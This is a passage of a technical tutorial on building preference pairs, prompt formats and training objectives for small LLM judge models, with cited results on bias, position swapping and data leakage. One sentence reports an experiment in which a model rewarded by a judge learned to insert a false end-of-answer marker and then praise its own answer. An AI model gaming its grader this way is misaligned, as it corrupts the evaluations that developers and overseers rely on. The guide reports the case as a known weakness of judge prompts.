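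Those two figures account for nearly all of the Llama judge's gain, since 35% × (69% − 50%) is 6.7 points. If ties had counted as errors, the same tie-breaking would have added 24 points, so ALMA's larger gain may partly reflect how its evaluation treated ties. A developer with a grading judge should try weighted scores before buying more labels, if the model's probabilities are available.

### Building pairs by flipping a label

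A grade shows that an answer failed, but not which part caused the failure. Graded answers to different questions also differ in topic, length and tone, and any of these could seem to explain the label. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) try to isolate the cause by pairing each answer with a second answer to the same question that should get the opposite label.

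1. They start with a question, one answer, a criterion such as factual correctness, and a label that says whether the answer meets it.
2. A first model, DeepSeek-V3.2, writes a new answer to the same question. If the original passes, the new answer should fail, and the other way round.
3. A second model, DeepSeek-R1, acts as auditor. It sees the two answers in both orders and picks the one that meets the criterion each time.
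4. If both verdicts agree with the original label, the pair goes into the training data in both orders. Otherwise the first model tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts, after which they discard the item.

Based on the training set sizes, about 91% of items ended up with an accepted pair. The rate was lowest for correctness, at about 85%. The auditor is independent of the judge, which is a Qwen model. But the auditor and the model that wrote the new answers both come from DeepSeek and may miss the same errors, so it is worth having a person read a sample of accepted pairs.

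Zangooei and colleagues trained a separate LoRA adapter on Qwen3-8B for each of six criteria: correctness, hallucination, criminal content, unsafe content, faithful use of tool parameters, and whether a text reads as AI-written. They report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "pass" and "fail" verdicts. An F1 score is high only if the judge finds most of the cases that deserve that verdict and raises few false alarms.

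| Judge | Macro-F1, average of six criteria |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on pairs only | 75.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, the best prompted frontier model | 78.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on single answers only | 87.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on single answers and pairs | 90.4 |

This judge is used pointwise, and every figure in the table measures how well it passes or fails single answers. Training on pairs alone added only 1.4 points because a pair shows which of two answers is better but not where the pass mark lies. A judge that internally scores a good answer 0.9 and a bad one 0.7 has ranked them correctly, but with a pass mark of 0.5 it will pass both.

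A developer who needs a pointwise judge therefore needs labelled single answers, which produced 13.4 of the 15.9 points gained here, and can use built pairs as a supplement. The results are much less informative for a pairwise judge, because Zangooei and colleagues did not test their judges on choosing between two answers. The pipeline is still a sensible way to make seed pairs, but the 90.4 result does not predict how well a pairwise judge would do with them.

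The 2.5-point gain from the added pairs is also uncertain. Adding them nearly doubled the number of training examples while the number of passes over the data stayed at four, so some of the gain may come from longer training. Each condition was trained only once. On unsafe content, the gain was 0.9 points, which is within the variation between repeated tests of the same judge.

The correctness score has a separate problem in that the judge's training and test sets can share questions. The items come from TruthfulQA, which supplies both correct and incorrect answers to questions about common misconceptions. Zangooei and colleagues split them by answer, so the judge could train on a question with its correct answer and be tested on the same question with an incorrect one. Splitting the data by question before building pairs avoids this overlap.

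The frontier models were at a disadvantage to the trained judge because they received only the written criterion and no labelled examples. The test for AI-written text also lowers their averages. Its labels were the majority vote of five other language models, and none of the three frontier models scored above 54 on it. On tool parameters, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT 5.6 beat the trained judge.

### Building pairs against known biases

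Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, built pairs to correct biases that a judge picks up from ordinary preference data. They examined the errors of several judges and identified six biases. A judge might prefer a longer answer, an answer with specific-sounding details such as a cited study, a summary of a text that the user forgot to attach, a continuation of the input text in place of a reply, an answer to a question buried inside that text, or a familiar fact that doesn't fit the instruction.

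They first asked GPT-4 to write wrong answers that showed a chosen bias, but these weren't difficult enough. Asking for a particular kind of error worked better. For 5,442 of the pairs, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote an answer that looked right but contained a false fact, left something out, went off topic or didn't fully follow the instruction. For example, one answer about opening an online store is correct except for the claim that the owner first needs a physical shop. GPT-4 then checked that each bad answer really was wrong. In the other 3,062 pairs, the worse answer is a polished reply to a slightly altered instruction.

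Park and colleagues also removed easy pairs, which were those that both GPT-3.5 and a judge they had already trained on ordinary data got right. This filter and the quality checks together removed about 60% of what they had generated and left 8,504 pairs.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 268,000 human preference examples, most of them single graded answers, with and without these new pairs.

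| Test (both answer orders) | Untrained | Base set | Base set and OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, average of adversarial sets | 44.8% | 63.7% | 76.3% |
| Park and colleagues' bias test | 51.2% | 66.3% | 85.0% |
| MT-Bench human preferences | 72.2% | 73.7% | 77.9% |

The bias test contains only 80 handmade pairs, but its results on requests with a missing text show why the additional data mattered. Training on the base set of ordinary preference data lowered accuracy on these requests from 61.5% to 34.6%. Adding the much smaller targeted set of 8,504 pairs raised it to 92.3%. Accuracy on the buried-question bias only reached 50%.

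The LLMBar gain overstates the general benefit because part of LLMBar consists of pairs made with the same altered-instruction method. When Park and colleagues left their altered-instruction pairs out of training, accuracy fell by 14 points on LLMBar but by only 0.4 on MT-Bench. Leaving out the pairs with planted errors lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points on every benchmark, so those pairs are the better choice for general use.

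Park and colleagues deliberately made the rejected answers longer than the chosen ones, whereas in most preference data the chosen answers are longer. They warn that a judge trained on this set alone could acquire the opposite biases, and recommend using it only alongside other data. The Skywork-Preference collection, released in October 2024, follows this advice by combining it with several other sets.

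### How construction gives the answer away

Suppose a developer makes each worse answer by deleting a fact from a good one. The worse answer is then shorter in every pair. A judge can get every training pair right by choosing the longer answer, so the labels don't train it to compare the answers' content.

Some clues to the correct answer are less obvious than length. In RewardBench's maths pairs, every correct answer has its final result in a box, and every incorrect one has it under the heading "# Answer". In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics. The accuracy of top reward models fell from above 95% to as low as 73%.

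Some developers save money by taking one answer from a large model and one from a small model of the same family, then labelling the large model's answer as better without reading either. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how much this gives away. Let p₁ be the share of the large model's answers that have some feature, such as bullet points, and p₂ the share of the small model's answers that have it. If the two models write independently, a rule that looks only at this feature predicts the label with accuracy

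½ + ½ |p₁ − p₂|

where a pair that doesn't differ on the feature counts as a coin flip. If 70% of one model's answers and 20% of the other's have bullet points, the rule is right 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help, because the gap stays the same.

The gap can also disappear in an average across subjects. Suppose the large model uses headings in 80% of its maths answers and 20% of its coding answers, and the small model does the reverse. With equal numbers of maths and coding pairs, headings don't predict the label overall, but they predict 80% of the labels within each subject. A judge can tell maths from code and apply a different rule to each.

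With real pairs of models, length or formatting can reveal which answer is labelled better. When Curci and colleagues paired Qwen3-4B with the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, the answer labelled better was longer in 82% of cases. The figure was 87% for two Gemma 2 models, compared with 55% in a dataset built from many models' answers and judged by a language model. Length gave no such clue in two pairings of OLMo 2 models, but formatting did in one of them. A classifier using eleven formatting features, but not length, reached an AUROC of 83% on maths answers from one set of pairs and 100% on another. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random better answer above a random worse one, so 100% means that formatting alone separated them perfectly.

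Human labels don't remove this problem if each answer's style reveals which model wrote it. In *Style over Substance*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of descriptions of the emotions in a video clip, with a human vote for the better description. They trained a simple classifier on only the lengths of the descriptions and the names of the models that wrote them, and it scored 65.8 on weighted F1. A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter judge given the text scored 66.5, and one also given the video scored 66.8.

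The judges weren't told which model had written each description, but the writing style revealed it. A basic text classifier could identify the model 99.5% of the time. The models' win rates ranged from 32% to 79%. On pairs where people had preferred the model that usually loses, the fine-tuned judges scored between 20 and 42, while guessing would score about 50. A model that wins 79% of the time may well write better descriptions, but a judge that has learned to recognise that model will miss its bad ones.

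### Testing for clues

A developer can extend the length-only classifier of Mukherjee and Sitaram to other clues. For each pair, the developer puts the two answers in random order and records the differences in length, bullets, headings, bold text and anything else that constructing the pairs might have affected. The developer then trains a logistic regression, which weights and adds these differences, to predict which answer is better. All pairs from the same question should go together into either the training set or the test set, as they did in the experiments of Curci and colleagues. If the developer knows which model wrote each answer, a second run should include that too.

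Longer answers sometimes are better, so a score well above 50% isn't always a fault. Comparing it with the score on a few hundred human-labelled pairs from the real task helps show whether it is. If length alone predicts 60% of those labels but 90% of the labels on built pairs, the way the pairs were built has added a length clue.

The developer should repeat the test for each topic. In the dataset behind *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025), chosen and rejected answers had nearly the same average length overall, but the chosen answers were clearly longer in the part that simulated the preferences of AI professors.

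The judge needs a separate check after training. Yang and colleagues measured their judge's accuracy separately on pairs where the clue pointed to the wrong answer and on pairs whose lengths differed by less than 15%. If accuracy falls well below 50% on the first group, the judge is relying on the clue.

The best fix is usually to change how the pairs are made. Editing a good answer leaves fewer clues than writing a bad one from scratch. *VaPR* (2025) made pairs for models that read images, using targeted edits that kept the two answers close in length and style, even for long answers. If edits tend to shorten the answer, the developer can replace a fact instead of deleting it.

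It also helps to vary which answer is the artificial one. Half the original answers in Zangooei and colleagues' data pass and half fail, so DeepSeek wrote the better answer in about half the pairs, and recognising its style doesn't reveal the label. However, in their own example, which asks how to pickpocket a stranger, the failing answer gives 33 words of instructions and the passing answer is a 48-word refusal, though they describe the two answers in their pairs as alike in style and length. A judge could learn from such pairs that refusals pass.

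Using more models to write the answers helps somewhat. Curci and colleagues drew answers from nine models, ranked in three tiers by benchmark scores, and trained four chat models on the resulting pairs. Three of the four improved more on average than when only two models wrote the answers, though all the gains stayed well below those from the dataset judged by a language model. The size of the effect may differ for a judge, since the trained models were ones that write answers.

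A developer with existing pairs can drop some until the longer answer is better about half the time within each topic. When the answers come from known models, Yang and colleagues recommend that each model win equally often against each opponent. This shrinks the dataset and discards the true information that some models are better. A milder correction is to include many exceptions, such as pairs where the shorter answer is better. In *WorldPM* (2025), which trained preference models on a very large scale, the model quickly learned the pairs where the longer answer won, but its accuracy on pairs where the shorter one won started at 57% and improved slowly over most of the training.

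### Choosing how many pairs, and which

Zangooei and colleagues used roughly 400 to 700 labelled answers for each of their narrow criteria before adding pairs. The LoRA experiments of Cao and colleagues suggested that broad preferences take thousands. A developer can check whether more would help by training one judge on half the pairs and another on all of them. If the second judge is more accurate on fresh pairs, more labels are probably worth buying.

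A judge learns more from hard pairs than from easy ones, but a filter that keeps pairs when two judges disagree with the label will also keep pairs whose label is wrong. Someone should read a sample of the pairs it keeps before training. It also makes sense to include some ordinary pairs, since the judge will mostly be used on them. Difficult pairs made up only about a tenth of Park and colleagues' pairwise data.

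The seed pairs should cover the topics the judge will see, with extra examples of rare but important cases. HelpSteer3-Preference is 46% general questions, 22% code, 20% non-English conversations and 12% science and mathematics. This mix is reasonable for a general assistant but poor for a legal search tool. If the developer has a large pool of unlabelled questions, they can group them by similarity and sample from every group so that common requests don't crowd out the rest. Yasunaga and colleagues did this with their chat model's training prompts and saw a small improvement.

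People disagree often enough that every project needs a rule for disputed labels. Of the 1,814 MT-Bench comparisons that Wang, Zhang and Choi used, only 1,132 had unanimous human votes. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings of each pair that agreed best. They dropped the pair if even those were more than two points apart, or if any rater had called both answers invalid. They then averaged the three ratings for each remaining pair and left out ties when training reward models. The remaining ratings agreed very closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because that figure was calculated after the filtering, it is weak evidence of how often people disagree at first.

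More raters per pair means fewer pairs for the same money. If each rater is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three is right about 90% of the time but costs three times as much. For training, a developer might buy one label per pair and pay for second and third opinions only where a first judge model disagrees with the label. The pairs used for checking should have three labels from the start, because an error in them distorts every later comparison.

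Pairs that still split the raters should stay out of the training set but are worth keeping separately. If one group of raters consistently prefers the brief answer and another the thorough one, more votes won't settle which is better, and the developer has to decide whose preference the judge should apply.

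## Writing each pair in the judge's prompt format

Once the pairs and labels are final, a script turns each pair into two training rows, one for each order of the answers. Each row contains the judge prompt with that pair filled in and the *target*, which is the reply the model should learn to give.

### One pair, two rows

For example, a pair might contain the question "Which months have exactly 30 days?", a short correct answer, and a longer one that wrongly includes August. The label marks the short answer as better, and the first row puts it in slot A.

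```
PROMPT
Compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one.
Criterion: factual correctness. Ignore length and style.

--- Question ---
Which months have exactly 30 days?

--- Answer A ---
April, June, September and November.

--- Answer B ---
There are four months with exactly 30 days in the calendar:
April, June, August and November.

--- End of answers ---
Give your reason in one or two sentences. Then write
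"Verdict: A" or "Verdict: B" on the last line.

TARGET
Answer B includes August, which has 31 days, and leaves out
September. Answer A names the right four months.
Verdict: A
```

The second row exchanges the answers and changes the target to match.

```
PROMPT
Compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one.
Criterion: factual correctness. Ignore length and style.

--- Question ---
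Which months have exactly 30 days?

--- Answer A ---
There are four months with exactly 30 days in the calendar:
April, June, August and November.

--- Answer B ---
April, June, September and November.

--- End of answers ---
Give your reason in one or two sentences. Then write
"Verdict: A" or "Verdict: B" on the last line.

TARGET
Answer A includes August, which has 31 days, and leaves out
September. Answer B names the right four months.
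Verdict: B
```

Every row has the same task and criterion, and only the question and answers change. The headings show where each answer starts and ends so that the judge doesn't mistake a line inside an answer for an instruction, but they don't stop deliberate tricks. In experiments reported in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a model rewarded by a judge learned to write a false end marker after its answer and then praise the answer.

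The closing instruction specifies the format of the reply so that a script can find the verdict. Models learn this format quickly from training. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, Vicuna-13B failed to produce a usable pair of scores on 77% of the validation questions before fine-tuning, while their fine-tuned judges always produced one.

Training usually counts only errors in the target, so the model learns to write judgments rather than prompts. Zangooei and colleagues trained this way and capped each row at 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). Long answers can exceed such a cap, and cutting them short would mostly damage the second one. That could teach the judge to prefer whichever answer comes first, so leaving out pairs that don't fit is safer.

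### The same wording in training and in use

A judge fine-tuned on one prompt wording may do worse when the prompt is reworded. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that judges fine-tuned to find the step where an AI agent went wrong lost 31 to 99 points of accuracy when the input changed but the correct answer did not. An 8-billion-parameter model that had not been fine-tuned lost 4.5 points.

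The simplest precaution is to keep the prompt in one file that both the training script and the program running the judge read, so that the words, spaces and line breaks all match. The developer should also check that both programs add the same chat formatting around each message, and that it is the formatting the model expects. If someone later improves the criterion's wording, the developer should retest the old judge on the held-out pairs and may need to retrain it.

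A judge that will be used with more than one prompt format should be trained on all of them. Zhu and colleagues showed this in 2023 with JudgeLM, using prompts that sometimes included a reference answer.

### What JudgeLM tested

Zhu and colleagues collected 105,000 questions and instructions from public datasets, gathered answers from 11 open models, and sampled two answers to each question. GPT-4 scored both answers and explained the scores twice for each question, once with a reference answer in the prompt and once without. They used 100,000 questions for training and 5,000 for validation. The training labels cost about $4,000.

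The judge's target gave the two scores first and the reasons afterwards. The higher score won, and equal scores meant a tie. Zhu and colleagues then tried three changes to the training rows:

- *Swap augmentation* adds a copy of each row with the answers, scores and answer numbers exchanged.
- *Reference support* puts a reference answer in the prompt.
- *Reference drop* removes the reference from a random selection of rows, so that the judge trains on both formats.

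They measured each change on a 7-billion-parameter judge trained on only 3,500 examples. They also tried moving the explanation ahead of the scores.

| Training rows | Reference given in the test? | Agreement with GPT-4 | Same verdict in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | 75.9% | 73.5% |
| Swap augmentation | No | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| Explanation before scores | No | 75.5% | 74.4% |
| Reference in every row | Yes | 80.2% | 81.2% |
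| Plain | Yes | 73.1% | 67.8% |
| Reference in every row | No | 75.7% | 73.4% |
| Reference drop | No | 76.9% | 77.1% |
| Reference drop | Yes | 80.4% | 81.2% |

References helped most, though part of that gain may come from GPT-4 having seen the same references when it wrote the labels. In the fifth row, a judge trained without references did worse when it was given one, even though the reference added information. Its bias toward the first answer also grew, from 19.8% of pairs to 29.4%. Reference drop removed the problem, and the resulting judge did at least as well in each format as a judge trained for that format alone.

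With the full training set, the changes seem to have made the judges more consistent but not more accurate. Without any of the three changes, the 33-billion-parameter judge agreed with GPT-4 on 90.1% of pairs and kept its verdict after a swap on 87.9%. With all three, the figures were 89.0% and 91.4%. The two smaller judges showed the same pattern. Agreement with GPT-4 is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. On a separate set with human labels, the 33-billion-parameter judge agreed with people 75.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4.

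### What swapping the answers does

Many preference datasets store the better answer first. If a script copied that order into the prompt, every target would be "A", and the model could get every training row right by always writing "A". Including each pair in both orders makes exactly half the targets "A". The balance also holds within every topic and language, so the judge can't learn that the first answer tends to win in coding questions, for example.

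An alternative that uses less compute is to include each pair once, in a random order. This balances the targets on average, but a topic with only 20 pairs could easily end up with 13 "A" targets and 7 "B" targets. Random order makes more sense with tens of thousands of pairs, when doubling the rows would add a lot of compute.

In *DashArena*, Wang and Deng (2026) measured the effect of swapping while keeping the amount of training equal. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads images as well as text, to compare interactive data dashboards built by language models. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled 255 pairs, and swapping turned them into 510 rows. They trained one judge on the 510 rows for two passes and another on the 255 original rows for four, so both saw 1,020 examples.

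On 99 pairs that people had also judged, the judge trained with swapping gave the same verdict in both orders 93.9% of the time, while the other judge did so 83.8% of the time. With so few pairs, the size of the gain is uncertain (95% interval of 1 to 19 points). The two judges' agreement with the human majority differed by 1 point, or about one pair.

Zhu and colleagues also found a clear gain in consistency and almost none in agreement. This is to be expected, because swapping the answers removes a distraction but adds no information about which one is better. A pair whose verdict changes with the order is judged correctly once and incorrectly once, so it counts as half correct in average accuracy. If training makes ten such pairs consistent, five of them right and five wrong, average accuracy stays the same while position-consistent accuracy gains five pairs.

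For the same reason, 255 pairs written in both orders still count as 255 pairs when a developer is deciding whether there is enough data. Two passes over the doubled file show the model each pair four times, which matters when choosing the number of passes.

Training a judge does not by itself remove position bias. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that one trained judge, RRM-7B, scored 75.8 or 29.6 on the same instruction-following test depending on the order of the answers. The paper's own judge was trained on randomly ordered answers, and its scores stayed stable when the order changed.

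If a row contains a rationale, the rationale has to change when the answers are swapped. Replacing every "A" with "B" also damages ordinary words, and then replacing every "B" with "A" turns both labels into "A". Phrases such as "the first answer" and "the latter" are easy to miss. One solution is to store each rationale with neutral names for the two answers and fill in the letters only when writing the row.

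### Keeping each question on one side of the split

The developer should divide the data into training and held-out sets before making the swapped copies. If one order of the months pair went into the training set and the other into the held-out set, the judge would be tested on answers it had already been trained on. All pairs that share a question should also go in the same set. Wang and Deng split their data by task, with 255 training pairs from 114 tasks and 45 test pairs from 20 others. Li and colleagues split by source question even though they were only setting confidence thresholds.

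Singh and colleagues trained three open models as judges on pairs of right and wrong answers to maths and general-knowledge questions, then tested the judges on new answers to the training questions and on entirely new questions. Nearly all the judges did worse on the new questions, even though the same models wrote the answers in both tests. A split that lets questions overlap between training and test sets will therefore usually overstate how well the judge handles unfamiliar ones. In most cases, the drop on new questions was smallest for judges trained by supervised fine-tuning.

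A team that tests each new version of its chatbot on the same 500 questions benefits from training the judge on those questions, as Singh and colleagues point out. The held-out set should then pair the same questions with answers from a model that contributed nothing to the training pairs.

### Verdict alone or rationale first

The shortest possible target is a single letter. It requires only the label, and the judge runs fast. JudgeLM's smallest version judged 5,000 pairs on eight GPUs in 3 minutes when it output only scores, and in 50 minutes when it also wrote reasons. The probability a verdict-only judge gives to its chosen label is also a convenient measure of confidence. Li and colleagues used it to send uncertain cases to a stronger model. This probability is less useful after a written rationale, because the rationale has usually committed the judge to one answer.

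A rationale helps when judging a pair requires reasoning, but only if the judge writes it before the verdict. JudgeLM puts its reasons after the scores, so they can explain the scores to a reader but can't change them.

In 2023, Zhu and colleagues found that explaining before the verdict made almost no difference to agreement. Liu and colleagues found a larger effect with a newer model. They trained pairwise judges from Qwen3-8B on labels from gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B chose the same answer as the larger model 79.8% of the time when it gave only a verdict and 85.0% when it reasoned first. Fine-tuning raised these rates to 90.0% and 94.8%. Besides the format, the fine-tuned reasoning judge had the advantages of training on the larger model's reasoning and a round of reinforcement learning.

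Longer reasoning went with better results in their pointwise judges, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement score that is 0 at chance level and 100 when agreement is perfect. Judges with 8 billion parameters scored 79.9 when they wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning, 86.0 with about 200 and 89.3 with about 980. A 14-billion-parameter judge that wrote no reasoning scored 87.8. A sentence or two of rationale may therefore do little for accuracy, and the length that clearly helped takes hundreds of times as many output tokens as a single letter.

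A preference label gives only the verdict, so rationales also need a source. Zangooei and colleagues had the model being trained write its own rationales and kept those that reached the right verdict. When the model couldn't reach it, they used a rationale from a teacher model. Human raters sometimes supply the rationales, as they did for HelpSteer3-Preference.

A verdict-only target is the sensible starting point for most small judges of style or helpfulness, because it keeps the low running cost that justified training a judge. Long rationales are better suited to maths, code and other tasks where the judge has to solve something.

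### Ties, reference answers and criteria

A judge can learn to call ties only if its training rows contain some. Pairs built from a right answer and a wrong one never tie, so their prompt should offer only "A" and "B". When raters call a tie, the target stays "tie" after the two answers swap positions. Wang and Deng offered a tie option, but their human annotators chose it in only 8 of 300 judgments. A judge can learn very little from a class that rare, so leaving those pairs out would lose almost nothing.

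If the strength of a preference matters, a five-point scale records more of it than a single letter. *UPA* (2026), which uses a prompted judge to compare prompts, asks for a score from 1 to 5 and runs each comparison in both orders. It subtracts the second score from 6, so that a high score favors the same prompt in both orders, and then averages the two scores. The same subtraction gives the new target when the pair in a training row is swapped. A 5 becomes a 1, a 4 becomes a 2, and a 3, which means a tie, stays a 3.

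A reference answer belongs in the prompt if one will be available when the judge is used and the judge tends to get facts wrong. Tasks such as marking exam questions already have references. For open-ended requests, someone would have to write each one, and a judge might then penalise good answers that take a different approach. If references will be available only some of the time, reference drop is the obvious choice.

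The criterion should match what the raters were asked. If they gave one overall preference, the prompt should ask for an overall preference, perhaps with a short list of what to consider. Wang and Deng's prompt mentioned analytical coverage, interaction and visual clarity but asked for a single verdict. Splitting an overall preference into a verdict on each quality would mean inventing labels.

When each pair has a separate label for each criterion, a judge can be trained to assess the criteria separately. For each of their six criteria, Zangooei and colleagues paired a separate LoRA adapter with a fixed block of text, based on a published evaluation prompt, that contains a role, the points to consider and a scoring guide. This keeps each task narrow, and the adapters are small enough to store and swap easily. A single judge that is trained on rows for all the criteria and reads the criterion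 from the prompt is easier to run, but their experiments don't show how it would compare.

Long criteria seem to help less after fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b write a scoring guide for each question and added it to the prompt of a 14-billion-parameter judge. Before fine-tuning, the guide raised the judge's agreement score from 41.7 to 60.9. After fine-tuning, it raised the score only from 87.8 to 89.7, presumably because the judge had already learned most of the guide's content from the labels. A short fixed criterion is enough for a first attempt and avoids calling a larger model for every question.

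### Meta's judge of text continuations

Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta (2026) used this kind of prompt at a larger scale in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*. They wanted to reward a language model during pretraining, the early stage when it learns from ordinary text, so they needed a judge that could read the start of a document and choose the better of two continuations, each about 128 tokens long.

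Llama-3.1-8B could not do this by prompting alone. Its accuracy on seven kinds of text ranged from 45.0% for books to 55.9% for Wikipedia, where chance is 50%. Llama-3.3-70B scored between 66.0% and 84.8%. The models tended to favour continuations that felt complete over those that fitted the context better, despite an instruction in the prompt to ignore incompleteness. Real text cut off at 128 tokens often stops mid-sentence, which puts it at a disadvantage with such a judge.

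Tan and colleagues used the real continuation of each text as the better answer. For the worse answer, they had Llama-3.3-70B rewrite that continuation, staying close to the original but adding factual errors or unsafe content. They put each pair into the judge prompt twice, once in each order, which gave 75,432 training samples (37,716 pairs) and 4,096 validation samples. In the prompt, they asked the judge which continuation was more coherent, told it to prefer the more factual and otherwise better one if both were coherent, and required it to name option 1 or option 2 on the last line.

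Tan and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. For each prompt, the judge wrote 16 judgments, and each received a reward of 1 if its verdict matched the label and 0 if it didn't. Tan and colleagues wanted the judge to reason before its verdict, and GRPO let them train this with only the label, while supervised fine-tuning would have required good written rationales for the judge to copy. The same prompts would work for supervised fine-tuning, with either the last line alone as the target or a rationale added from another source.

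After 500 training steps, the judge scored above 90% on the validation samples, and its score on choosing continuations was still rising when training stopped. At the same time, it trained on a smaller set of 3,192 samples for judging whether a single text was safe, and it learned this task faster.

The validation pairs came from the same 70-billion-parameter model and spoiling instructions as the training pairs. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the judge recognising that model's edits, a kind of clue that constructed pairs often contain. The instructions also asked for false or unsafe text, while the judge prompt asked about coherence first, so the labels covered only part of the stated criterion.

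As a separate check on the fine-tuned judge, Tan and colleagues used its rewards to train a 1.4-billion-parameter model. They trained another with rewards from GPT-OSS-120B, which they prompted but did not fine-tune. Text from the model trained with the fine-tuned judge beat the original model's in 72.1% of comparisons, and text from the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B did so in 84.3%. GPT-OSS-120B also decided those comparisons, which may have favoured the model trained with its rewards. Still, 72.1% is well above the 50% expected from no improvement, so the small judge had learned something that applied to text outside its training pairs.

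## Training the judge and choosing the objective

After writing the rows, the developer has to choose an *objective*, the quantity that training increases or decreases. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs only the rows. The main alternatives, direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning, also use the judge's mistakes and take more work to run.

### The loss in supervised fine-tuning

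A language model writes one token at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. SFT raises the probabilities of the tokens in the target. The loss for one row is

L = −[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})]

where x is the filled-in judge prompt, y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the target, and log is the natural logarithm. The sum leaves out the prompt's own tokens, which the training program *masks*.

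With a verdict-only target, the sum has one term (ignoring the marker that ends the reply). If the judge gives the right letter a probability of 0.55, the loss is −log 0.55, or 0.60. At 0.90, the loss is 0.11. If the judge gives the wrong letter 0.90 and the right one 0.10, the loss is 2.30, so confident mistakes produce by far the largest losses. Since the two letters' probabilities add to almost 1, raising one lowers the other.

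Suppose a 200-token rationale comes before the verdict. The loss then has 201 terms, and 200 of them measure how well the model predicts the rationale's wording. If those tokens have an average loss of 1.0, raising the probability of the correct verdict letter from 0.55 to 0.90 lowers the total loss from 200.60 to 200.11. Lowering the loss on each rationale token by a quarter of one percent would reduce the total by about as much.

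The verdict term also stops measuring judgment. Once the rationale includes the point that answer B wrongly lists August, almost any model will write "A" at the end, so that term is near zero whether or not the model could have found the mistake itself. The decision is made in the few earlier tokens that name the fault. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, warn that long rationales can dilute the training signal in this way. For their SFR-Judge models, they made 15% of the training data verdict-only by removing the rationale from those examples. They report that these examples were critical even for a judge that writes rationales in use.

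A developer who mixes verdict-only rows with rows that include a rationale should check how the training program averages the loss. If it averages over all the target tokens in a batch, a verdict-only row counts about 1/200 as much as a row with a long rationale. Averaging within each row first gives the two equal weight.

### A complete recipe with one-letter targets

In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) trained a judge to stand in for human raters while they compared other training methods. They started from Pythia-2.8B, a small open model with no instruction training. Their prompt contains the instruction and the two candidate responses, and ends with "The better answer is Candidate Response", so the next token has to be the letter of the chosen response. Each pair of responses gives two training rows, one for each order. Each row has up to 511 prompt tokens and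 one target token.

The trained judge got 68.8% of the evaluation rows right, and doubling the length limit made no difference. Zhang and Ranganath give no score for the untrained model and no rate of agreement between raters, so it is hard to tell how much higher the score could have been.

When the judge is used, its probabilities are averaged over both orders of the two answers. If it gives an answer a 70% chance of being better when that answer is in slot A and 60% when it is in slot B, the averaged preference is 65%.

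To simulate raters with firmer opinions, Zhang and Ranganath then divided the log-odds by 0.2, which turns a probability of 65% into about 96%. This scaling never changes which answer wins, so someone who just wants a judge can skip it.

### Model, settings and checkpoints

Four other projects are useful starting points. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained Con-J, a judge of text creation, maths and code. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) compared several objectives on the same data. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained RISE-Judge in two stages, and *Beyond Correctness* (de Oliveira, Gwinnutt and colleagues, 2026) trained biomedical judges.

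| Judge | Objective | Learning rate | Passes over the data | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | SFT, verdict only | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | not given | 64 |
| Think-J | SFT | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 | 64 per GPU |
| RISE-Judge, 32B | SFT | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 | 128 |
| Biomedical, 8B | SFT with LoRA | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 | 16 |
| Con-J, 7B | DPO | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | not given | 24 |
| Think-J | DPO | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 64 per GPU |
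| RISE-Judge, 32B | DPO | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 32 |
| Biomedical, 8B | Reinforcement learning with LoRA | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | not given |

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. The SFT rates in the table differ by a factor of 40, so it is better to try a few than to copy one. For another model in the same paper, Zhang and Ranganath tried five rates between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶ and kept 5 × 10⁻⁷. For SFT on an instruction-tuned model of 7 or 8 billion parameters, I think anything from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ could work, with two or three passes over the data.

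DPO and reinforcement learning mostly use lower rates, around 10⁻⁶.

An instruction-tuned model is the usual starting point because it can already follow the judge prompt. Its initial score matters less than it seems. In the tests of Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B led Llama-3-8B by 8.6 points before training but by only 1.2 after their best training. Larger models tend to score higher but need more compute. The SFR-Judge models averaged 80.9% on seven pairwise benchmarks with 8 billion parameters and 84.3% with 70 billion, counting the better of two answer orders. An early check that the model and the training software work together is also worthwhile. De Oliveira and colleagues also tried Qwen models but dropped them because many of their outputs broke the required format.

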